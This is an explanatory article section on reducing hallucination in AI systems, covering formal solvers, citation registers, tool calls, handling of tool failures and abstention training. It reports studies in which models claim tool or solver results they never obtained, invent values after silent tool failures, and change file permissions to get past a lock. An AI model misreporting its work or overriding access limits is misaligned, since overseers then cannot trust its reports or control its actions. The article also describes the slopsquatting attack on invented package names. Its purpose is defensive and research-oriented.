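Mr Ito is a permanent employee who has worked for 14 months, and the model answers that he is eligible. This answer follows from the rule and the facts, because he cannot be ineligible if they are true. If his form did not state whether he is permanent, the solver could not settle the claim, and the system could ask for the missing detail.

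The logical step is much more reliable than a language model's opinion. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining neural networks with formal methods, points out that a proof checker or solver gives a sound verdict, while even a strong language model judge sometimes accepts errors. But the verdict is sound only for the formula, which may not match the original rule. If the translator reverses the arrow in the study-leave rule, the formula means "only permanent staff with 12 months' service are eligible". The solver can then no longer confirm that Mr Ito is eligible, and it will "prove" that a temporary colleague is ineligible, which the original rule did not state.

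Reversed conditions are one of the translation errors in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), along with confusing "all" with "some" and adding or dropping "not". Other studies describe the damage such errors do:

- In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that translations added assumptions with no basis in the text, for example that an obligation survives the end of a contract.
- In program checking, *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) found that the translator sometimes left out a condition from earlier in the text. An error of this kind can make the checker flag a correct step as wrong.

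*Know Your Limits* also describes models that reported a solver's verdict without running the solver, giving "entailment" or "contradiction" when the solver's actual result was "neutral". The surrounding software should therefore run the solver and read its result directly.

One way to check the translation is to produce a second one by a different method. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses fixed rules to derive reference formulas from the sentence's grammatical structure, then uses a solver to test whether the language model's formula is equivalent to them. For a policy that changes once a year, a person can also read every rule and try it on cases with known outcomes.

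Long arguments often contain steps that do not translate well into formal language. The method in *Prove What You Can* (2026) sends each step to a theorem prover separately and leaves out any the prover cannot confirm, without counting them as false. The share of steps confirmed helps predict whether the conclusion is reliable.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check of this kind. Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own best-case figure. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, specifies that the figure applies to unambiguous translations, and reports that customers find the repeated tuning of a policy the hardest part. A buyer also needs to know how many wrong answers pass the check, which means testing the product on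 the buyer's own policy with questions worded the way staff ask them.

### Looking up citations

The best check for a made-up reference is to look it up in a register of journal articles, court judgments or licensed medicines. The register exists independently of the model, so it is unlikely to contain the same invention. Asking the model about the reference is a weaker check, because a model can be consistently wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues mention a method of this kind, in which Agrawal and colleagues ask a model direct and indirect questions about a reference and look for inconsistent answers.

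Looking up a reference takes several steps, and the reference can fail at any of them. Suppose a model cites an article and gives its DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for each article.

1. A program searches the register for the code. If there is no entry, the model may have invented the reference or mistyped the code, so the program also searches by title.
2. It compares the title, authors, year and journal with the entry. A real code attached to the wrong title is a common-sense warning sign that the model has assembled the reference from parts.
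3. It checks the current status, since a journal may have retracted the article or a higher court may have overturned the judgment.
4. A person or a model reads the cited passage and decides whether it supports the claim.

The first three stages take little effort and are nearly exact. The fourth requires interpretation, and a team that skips it will pass a real judgment cited for something the court never decided. Registers also have gaps, particularly for old articles and unpublished judgments, so a reference with no entry should be flagged rather than automatically deleted. A general web search is a poor substitute for a register because other people may already have published the same invented reference.

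### Which claims are cheap to check

An ordinary program can check many of the details that do the most harm when they are wrong. These checks cost almost nothing and raise few false alarms, so it makes sense to run them before paying for a second model.

| Claim | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Search the source for the exact words | A missing "not" just before the quotation |
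| Sum or unit conversion | Recalculate it | Wrong figures going into the sum |
| Identifier, such as a patient number | Test the check digit, then look it up | A valid number that belongs to someone else |
| Date or dose copied from a record | Compare it with the field in the record | An error in the record itself |

The last digit of a ten-digit NHS number, which identifies a patient in England, is a check digit calculated from the other nine. About one in 11 random ten-digit numbers has a correct check digit, so this check alone can miss an invented number. Looking the number up and comparing the name and date of birth catches nearly all of the invented numbers that pass.

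None of these checks finds omissions. A discharge summary can pass every test in the table and still leave out a penicillin allergy. A program can confirm that the allergy field is present, but finding an unexpected omission requires reading the whole record and deciding what matters. Chain-of-verification does not help, since its questions come from the draft.

A program can check only part of a causal claim. For the sentence "Mrs Bell fell because of her new blood pressure tablets", it can confirm from the record that she started the tablets on Monday and fell on Wednesday, but those dates don't show that the tablets caused the fall. New blood pressure tablets and falls often appear together in medical text, so a second model may rate the explanation as plausible for the same reason the first one wrote it. The system can label the cause as unverified and send the claim to a clinician.

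Judgements such as "this clause is reasonable" or "the beam needs no further inspection" cannot be looked up in a register. A solver can test whether they meet a written standard, if one exists and the translation into formal logic is accurate. Otherwise, a verifier can check the facts behind the judgement, but a qualified person must make the decision.

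## Moving calculations, records and actions to tools

A verifier looks for false statements after a model has written them, whereas a tool can prevent some of them by computing or copying a value that the model would otherwise have to recall. In a tool call, the model sends a request to an outside program, which returns a result. The program may be a calculator, an interpreter that runs code written by the model, a database query or a search that retrieves documents. With a fixed template, the model does not have to produce the wording either, because someone writes the sentence once and a program fills in the blanks.

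Moving calculations to tools can greatly reduce errors. In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell and colleagues (2025) gave models calculators, each built for one medical formula. Wrong answers fell from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based models and from 88% to 16% for LLaMa-based ones. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, the calculators also worked better than retrieval or a code interpreter alone. A model that writes its own code still has to supply the formula itself, which may explain the advantage over a code interpreter.

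A calculator still depends on the numbers it receives. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) marked medical calculations separately for the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's notes and the arithmetic. Under this marking, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, because earlier marking had missed errors in the steps. A calculator removes the arithmetic errors and, if it has the right formula built in, the formula errors too, but it can't correct a value that the model misread in the notes, such as a potassium level.

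### One dose from request to answer

Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of an invented antibiotic that patients receive at 7.5 mg per kilogram. Mr Varga weighs 48 kg, so the dose is

$$7.5 \times 48 = 360 \text{ mg}.$$

| Step | In the example | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | The model names the dose calculator | It invents a tool or answers from memory |
| Writing the arguments | It gives the drug and the weight | It invents the weight or copies another patient's |
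| Running the program | The calculator multiplies 7.5 by 48 | The formula is wrong or the program fails |
| Returning the result | The software passes "360 mg" to the model | The result is incomplete, out of date or empty |
| Wording the answer | The model writes "Give 360 mg" | It changes the figure or adds an unsupported "twice a day" |

Now suppose nobody has recorded Mr Varga's weight. If the model fills in 70 kg, a plausible weight for an adult, the calculator correctly returns 525 mg, which is 46% too much for him. Using the calculator makes this error more dangerous, because a doctor who sees that it produced the figure has less reason to question it. The call must stop with a message that the weight is missing.

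### Invented tools and calls that never ran

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested what small open models do when a request needs a tool they don't have. Qwen2.5-7B invented a tool in 34.8% of its responses. After reinforcement learning that taught it to reason in writing before using tools, it invented one in 90.2% of them. The same training without the written reasoning raised the rate only to 41.4%. Training on school maths problems, which involve no tools, also raised the rate.

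Reasoning therefore seems to be part of the cause, but the model that reasoned also learned far more from the training. It scored 0.45 on real tool tasks, compared with 0.28 for the other version, so some of the difference may come from how much the training changed it. Switching on Qwen3-32B's optional reasoning mode raised the rate only from 5.1% to 8.8%. Telling the heavily trained model not to use tools it had not been given barely lowered the rate, to 87.5%.

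The software that runs the tools can reject any call to a name it doesn't recognise, so calls to invented tools are fairly easy to stop. A model that makes no call and reports a result anyway is harder to catch. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 older models for this behaviour, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The rate at which it occurred ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small open model.

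Much of the problem comes from the software around the models. In 469 runs with commercial models, the software executed no tool calls. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text, and the software accepted the answer without running the request. The obvious fix is to stop the model as soon as it has written a request and accept an answer only after the result has come back. The interface also affects how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs under this software and in 93.5% through its native tool-calling interface.

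A team that reads only the final answers can miss the problem. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% when a program compared a few words of its answers with a reference text, but 5.6% when Gurram checked the same runs against the record of what the tools had done.

### Required fields with no default

Gurram also tested the effect of a wrong argument by having a program replace one correct value in the first call of each run with a wrong but valid one, such as a different city or another patient's number. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The models could have noticed, for example, that a result was for the wrong city and tried again, but they rarely did. When a panel of three language models judged the same answers against descriptions of the tasks, the measured rise was only 2.5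 percentage points.

Models seldom recover from a wrong argument, so a tool should not run without a real value for every argument that affects the result, and none of these arguments should have a default. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, similarly requires the model to ask for a missing value or explain why it can't proceed, and gives a score of zero for any invented argument.

The model can fill a compulsory field with an invented weight, such as "70". It is safer for the model to pass only Mr Varga's patient number and for the calculator to read the weight, its unit and the date it was measured from his record. If the record has no weight, the calculator returns an error. If the weight appears only in free text, the model can supply the sentence it came from, and the program can check that both the sentence and the number are in the notes. None of these studies compares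 the same tool with and without these designs, so the case for them rests on how they work and on the harm that wrong inputs cause.

### Invented names and approved lists

The best measurements of invented identifiers come from programming. Programmers download ready-made code, called packages, from public registries by name, and a model that writes code also writes these names. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The samples and follow-up prompts yielded 2.23 million package references, 19.7% of which named packages that did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%.

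Anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install it. This attack, known as slopsquatting, works best when models invent the same names repeatedly. When the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and reran each one ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did.

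Newer commercial models are not much better than the best of 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, and all five models invented the same 104 names. (An earlier version of the study reported rates about a quarter higher, partly because it counted correct code whose module name differs from the package name.) About 1% of the invented names were registered as packages within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

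Looking up a package name in the public registry is a poor defence, because a successful attacker will already have registered it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the suspect names from local coding models were already in the Python registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Checking a citation in a register of court judgments doesn't have this problem, because strangers cannot add entries.

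A list that the organisation controls is much safer. There are two ways to use one:

- The software can show the model valid names and leave it free to write others. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieving information for the prompt in this way cut the Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. DoLa, which changes how the model picks tokens, made it worse, at 32.3%.
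- The software can accept only names on the list, so an invented one cannot get through. *PackMonitor* (2026) builds the restriction into the generation of the text itself.

The second approach suits patient numbers, drug codes and cost centres just as well. However, a list guarantees only that an identifier exists. Most of the swapped values in Gurram's experiment were valid but belonged to the wrong place or person, and they did great damage. The software should therefore return the patient's name and date of birth with every result, so that a person or program can compare them with the request.

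### Failures without an error message

Tools often fail in ordinary work, as when a file won't open or a database returns half of what it should. How the model reacts depends heavily on whether it receives an error message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash request an exact value, such as an account balance, from a tool they had set up never to return a usable one. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value anyway or blamed a policy or limitation that did not exist.

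When the tool returned "status: error", none of 172 responses was dishonest. When it returned "status: ok" with the value blacked out, 45.3% of responses were dishonest. The rate was 23.3% for corrupted values and 18.6% for outdated ones. Overall, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, compared with 24.7% under the standard instructions of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. None of the nine frameworks the team examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

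One added instruction cut dishonest responses in this test from 14.1% to 0.87%. It required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and it listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to report failure, left the rate at 6.5%. An ordinary program can also read the status line and block the answer if the status is FAILED. But every call in the test failed, so the experiment does not show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

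More realistic tasks gave worse results. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases and introduced faults in the tools. Of 2,100 runs with a fault, 17.3% ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and was 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the other recent model. Explicit errors such as a timeout or a refused permission still led to invented answers in 6% to 15% of runs. Clear error messages therefore help a lot but do not prevent every invented answer, at least when an agent has several steps left in which to improvise.

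Partial data did the most harm, leading agents to invent answers in 38.3% of runs. In one run, an agent that had received half of the rows reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750. Sethi and colleagues found that cut-off results led to invented answers in only 3.5% of runs, probably because the cut came before the requested value and left a visible gap, whereas a sales table missing half its rows can look complete.

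An instruction can't fix this, because the model does not detect that anything is missing. When Kaynar and colleagues told the agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, the rate of invented answers fell from 15% to 6% for refused permissions but did not fall for partial data. Written reasoning did help, since removing it raised the rate from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% for partial data. *The Reasoning Trap* found that training a model to reason made it more likely to invent a tool. The two findings are compatible, because reasoning can still give a model the chance to notice that a result looks wrong.

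The better place for the repair is the program that passes the result to the model. It can compare the number of rows received with the number in the database, check whether a field is blank or out of date, and report any problem it finds as an explicit error. It can also have the database add up the column, so that the model never handles the rows. Sethi and colleagues propose making hidden failures visible in this way but did not test the idea. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, adds that limitations should stay visible through to the final output, since a search that was cut off can otherwise lead to a firm conclusion.

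### Taking the final figures from the log

Once the calculator has returned 360 mg, the model doesn't need to type the number again. The software can store each result in a log and give the model a label for it. The model writes "Give [dose] to [patient]", and the software replaces the labels with the logged values. If the log has no dose, the software withholds the sentence.

The alternative, letting the model write freely and then searching its answer for numbers that are not in the log, works less well. One of Gurram's safeguards did this for GPT-4o-mini, and only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. Kaynar and colleagues built a more careful version, in which a program looks for an answer's main values in the tool results and recalculates totals. A stronger language model checks for other problems and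 can send the answer back to the agent for revision. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and invented ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

With partial data, though, the invented answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a sum of half the rows still matches the log. A template would miss the same error, and it wouldn't prevent the model from writing something false around the number, such as that the dose is safe in kidney failure.

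The log can help find hidden failures if it records how each call went. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), models extract values from component datasheets. A detector placed where the software runs each tool found all 32 planted failures with GPT-5.1 and all 21 with Qwen3.6-27B. It raised no false alarms, but on only 25 different claims, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11%. These results do not apply to the version in commercial service, which uses different rules.

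### Actions that are hard to undo

A wrong figure in a tool call that orders a drug or cancels an operation takes effect at once, whereas a wrong figure in an answer does no harm until someone uses it. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, therefore fails an agent that sends an invented value to a tool that changes records, even if the call succeeds.

For such calls, the software should hold the request until a person confirms it. The confirmation screen should show the call's actual arguments, such as "Cancel: Varga, knee replacement, 14 May", because a summary by the model could repeat the mistake the person is supposed to catch. Afterwards the software should read the record back, since a model may report a booking that never went through. It also needs to recognise repeated requests. If the reply to a successful order gets lost, the agent may try again and order the drug twice.

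Changing file permissions belongs in this group, though it is easy to overlook. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped their agents from doing this. When they lifted the restriction, the share of correct answers DeepSeek-V4 gave after a refused permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This was a success in the experiment because the locked file was an artificial fault, but in a hospital someone may have locked the file on purpose.

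### What the safeguards cost

Simple checks on fields and lists take almost no time, but supervision by another model takes longer. The supervising model in Kaynar and colleagues' system averaged 6.4 calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found that agents used more than ten times as many tokens as the models alone and took more than twice as long, with a modest gain in accuracy. The agents' built-in safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations, but hallucinations were still common.

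Safeguards also reduce coverage, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the error penalty $L$. With supervision, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 5.7 fewer correct answers per 100 runs and 6.9 fewer invented ones. If an honest report of failure scores zero, the change in score is

$$-5.7 + 6.9L ,$$

which is positive when $L$ is above about 0.83. Almost any serious use meets that condition. Gurram's monitor, which withholds an answer after repeated tool errors or an unrecognised number, is a warning in the other direction. On 475 tasks, GPT-4o-mini got 144 right without it and 41 with it. The unmonitored model had been wrong on 100 of the 186 tasks that the monitor declined, when declining at random would have caught about 130 errors. Some of this is chance variation between runs, but the monitor bought its lower error rate mainly by answering less.

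The tools themselves can also be wrong. *AgentMD* had a language model build 2,164 clinical calculators from published papers. The calculators raised accuracy on risk prediction to 87.7%, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone, but their own reported accuracy in quality checks was only "over 85%". A calculator with the wrong formula gives the same wrong answer every time, so asking again won't expose the error. Someone has to test each calculator on cases with known answers, and test it again when the formula or the units in the record change.

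Even Goodell and colleagues' 4.8% error rate is too high for some uses. Without further checks, giving those answers is better than abstaining only if $L$ is below $95.2/4.8$, or about 20, and $L$ may well be higher for a wrong dose. If doctors always ask for doses in the same way, the hospital doesn't need a language model. The doctor can pick the patient and the drug from two menus, and a program can read the patient's weight and print the dose. A model is useful when requests arrive as free text, and it can then be used only to identify which patient and which drug the doctor means.

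## Training a model to admit what it does not know

Tools and checks work around a model's errors, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples. A team might fine-tune a model to add facts it lacks, such as a hospital's own drug list. It might also fine-tune a model to use the facts it already has more honestly, by answering when it is likely to be right and abstaining or asking when it isn't. These two aims need different data, and adding facts carelessly can make the model worse at judging when to answer.

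### Adding new facts can damage old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this damage in PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short questions such as who founded Science of Mind. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown to the model if no answer was right. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

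The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. With an equal mix of the two, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy had fallen to 38.8% by the time the model had learned all the examples. Training on unknown facts alone did the most harm, reducing accuracy on the questions that the original model had answered most reliably from 95.6% early in training to 55.8% at the end. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts from the training data avoided most of the damage.

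Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was probably learning a habit of giving answers that had no basis in what it knew. That explanation fits the fact that accuracy also fell on kinds of question that the fine-tuning data did not include. In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) got a different result. They taught small open models invented facts, some about places with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and some about random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". Both kinds of fact should create a habit of baseless answering. But the facts with realistic names damaged the model's knowledge of real places, and the damage grew with the number of facts, while even a million facts about random codes did almost no harm. The main cause therefore seems to be interference between similar names. If that holds for larger models,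 teaching a model a list of new drugs could damage its knowledge of existing ones, because drug names resemble one another.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested two remedies. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Ordinary fine-tuning cost it about 15 percentage points of accuracy on other facts it had known. The first remedy, self-distillation, adds a second term to the training loss:

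$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the new examples} + \lambda \cdot D(\text{teacher}, \text{student}) .$$

The student is the model in training, and the teacher is a frozen copy of it from an early stage. $D$ measures how far the student's token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, so the student can learn a new fact but is penalized for changing anything else. This method cut the loss of old knowledge to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Several methods that restrain the changes with less computation did little better than ordinary fine-tuning. One was LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights.

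The second remedy, training only the attention layers, suits a team that wants to change how the model answers without teaching it facts. The model learned the format of the task but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept almost all of its old knowledge. On 15,000 ordinary instructions, which contain facts only incidentally, both remedies again preserved old knowledge, but attention-only training lost some of the improvement in answer quality.

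Self-distillation makes it safer to add facts, but a fact stored in a model's weights is still hard to inspect or update. A database and a tool call remain the better choice for a drug list that changes every month.

### Relabelling failed questions as "I don't know"

The simplest way to train abstention uses the model's own failures:

1. Ask the model each training question several times.
2. If it can answer, keep the right answer as the training target.
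3. If it fails, replace the target with "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this on their half-and-half mixture. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 43 and 57 for the best model without relabelling. The relabelled model scores higher whenever the error penalty $L$ is above about 0.2, as it would be in practically any serious use. Relabelling also prevented the loss of accuracy that came with longer training.

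The method can fail badly outside the subject of its training data. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline, sampling 256 answers to each factual question and relabelling the questions that the model never got right. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91.3% of school maths problems and solved 2.4%, while the original model had solved 83.0%.

Choosing which questions to label "I don't know" is difficult. If a team relabels a question after one failed attempt, it will relabel a fifth of the questions that the model gets right 80% of the time. If it waits for 256 failures in a row, a question that the model gets right only 2% of the time will keep its answer with a probability of $1-0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%, and fine-tuning will train the model to answer it. A team with a confidence threshold $t$ could instead relabel the questions on which the share of right answers falls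 below $t$. Even then, the labels describe the model before fine-tuning, which may change what it knows.

To reduce needless abstention, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, propose VeriFY, which trains a model to check itself in writing before it commits to an answer. Each training example contains a first answer, a related question that tests it, an answer to that question, a second attempt at the original question, and a verdict on whether the two attempts agree. If they disagree, the example ends in an abstention. Some examples contain false answers, which the model might learn as facts. One version of the method masks these answers, so the model sees them during training but does not learn to produce them.

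The team tested eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on trivia questions. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, with scores for each of two error penalties.

| Gemma-2-9B | Right | Wrong | Score at $L=1$ | Score at $L=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 55.0 | −121.0 |
| Relabelling | 64.3% | 6.9% | 57.4 | 2.2 |
| VeriFY without masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 63.9 | 11.1 |
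| VeriFY with masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 64.7 | −15.3 |

Altinisik and colleagues prefer the masked version because it keeps more of the right answers, but at a penalty of $L=9$ it scores worse than a system that declines every question. The unmasked version gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than relabelling. The ranking varies among the other seven models, so a team needs to calculate the scores for its own penalty before it rejects a method as too cautious.

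Training examples made for one model may not work on another. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on only 0.3% of questions after being trained on examples that Gemma-2-9B had generated. An operator who switches to a different family of models will probably have to generate the data again. Relabelling has the same drawback. Altinisik and colleagues trace their version of it to Meta's training of Llama 3, so its use is not limited to the laboratory.

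### Rewards that make abstention pay

Reinforcement learning can train a model to admit ignorance without example answers that do so. In the version most of these studies use, the model answers the same question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, the model learns nothing from a group that contains only those two. Giving abstention its own reward fixes this.

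Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$. As with the points in the I-CALM prompt, answering with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average, so it pays better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2} .$$

Subtracting $r$ from all three rewards doesn't change which choice is best. It leaves $1-r$ for a right answer, $-(1+r)$ for a wrong one and zero for abstaining, so the reward corresponds to an error penalty of

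$$L = \frac{1+r}{1-r} .$$

A neutral reward of $r=0$ suits a use in which one wrong answer cancels one right one. A use with $L=9$ needs $r=0.8$.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of $r$ on two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams and had four options, plus "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

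| $r$ | Answer when $p$ is above | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49, 51, 0 | 61, 39, 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46, 46, 7 | 60, 33, 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15, 6, 78 | 56, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10, 41 |

The first row matches the formula. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at $r=-0.5$ abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, and neither model abstained. A model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would switch from always answering to always abstaining as the threshold passed its overall accuracy. Granite, which got 47% right before training, nearly does this. Qwen's abstentions increase more gradually as the threshold rises, and at $r=0.3$ it is right on 82% of the questions it attempts. The test had only about 100 questions, so these percentages could be off by up to ten points.

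On open-ended maths problems, reinforcement learning alone failed to teach Granite to abstain. The original model almost never wrote "I don't know", so training had almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". This worked better than relabelling the questions the model had failed, probably because relabelling made it abstain so often that it could not recover.

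They point out that the random method halved the original model's wrong answers. But reinforcement learning without abstention raised accuracy to 66%, with 34% wrong, compared with 35% right and 26% wrong for the random method. The random method scores higher only when the penalty $L$ exceeds about 3.9, and at that penalty both models score below zero.

Wei and colleagues had more success with somewhat larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their method, TruthRL, uses $r=0$. They trained the models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. The table gives the averages for Llama without retrieval.

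| Llama-3.1-8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Relabelling | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL removed more than half of the wrong answers but also lost about one right answer per 100 questions. It did not reduce performance on school maths, where the model solved 84.6% of the problems. Rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention, as expected from the incentive argument about right-or-wrong grading.

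Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, and concluded that a neutral reward gives the best balance. But they measured truthfulness as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which assumes $L=1$, the penalty that a neutral reward matches. In that test, which included retrieved documents, the neutral reward gave 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and the reward of 0.5 gave 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong. With these results, the higher reward is better when $L$ is above about 1.7. A team should therefore set $r$ from its own penalty instead of copying the published value.

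High penalties are hard to use in this kind of training, because a small model given a generous reward for abstaining may abstain from every question, as Granite did. A fixed reward also builds a single threshold for answering into the weights, but a hospital may need a stricter one for doses than for appointment letters.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training the model to state an accurate probability avoids both problems, since the team can apply any threshold afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. It earns 1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

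$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2\,\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

The second term is zero only when $q=p$, so stating the true probability gives the highest score. That score is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic calibration score lacks this second property. It also favours honest confidence, but its penalties can outweigh the reward for being right. An answer with an honest confidence of 50% earns $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$ on average, while an answer that the model knows is wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, earns 0. The model could therefore gain by giving deliberately wrong answers.

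Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with accompanying passages. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer. They compared RLCR with the usual method of rewarding only correct answers.

| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question: usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same kind of question: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
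| Six other question sets: usual reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other question sets: RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After the usual training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made that confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. RLCR also generalized to new material better than a separate model trained to judge the answers. But an AUROC of 0.69 is modest, and a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is far too large to use the stated confidence without recalibrating it. At a strict threshold, a model like this would have to decline most requests.

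### Training on solvable problems alone

Many developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on maths problems that all have answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that this makes models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. The other models showed similar drops.

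They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which another model created by deleting a key condition, making it vague or adding a contradiction. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or declining an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. After this training, the same Qwen model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy on ordinary school maths fell from 90% to 85%.

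The right proportion of altered problems depended on the model. Replacing 1% of the problems did little for any model, and the smallest needed 30%. At 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell by about ten points for two models. Two authors checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and judged about 87% of them correct.

Shi and colleagues report that the training generalised beyond maths, because the Qwen model also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. But they tested answerable questions only in maths, so a model that had learned to decline everything except maths would score just as well. Relabelling has produced a similar failure in the other direction. The reward also gives a model no reason to admit that it can't solve an answerable problem, since declining and guessing wrong both score zero. It trains the model to check whether the prompt contains enough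 information, rather than whether it knows the answer itself.

### Teaching a model to name what is missing

A bare "I don't know" leaves the user to work out what the request lacked. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to explain what is missing when it abstains. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, abstaining earned a reward of 0.3, and correctly explaining what was missing, as judged by a small verifier model, earned a further 0.7. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.

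| | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and named the gap | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
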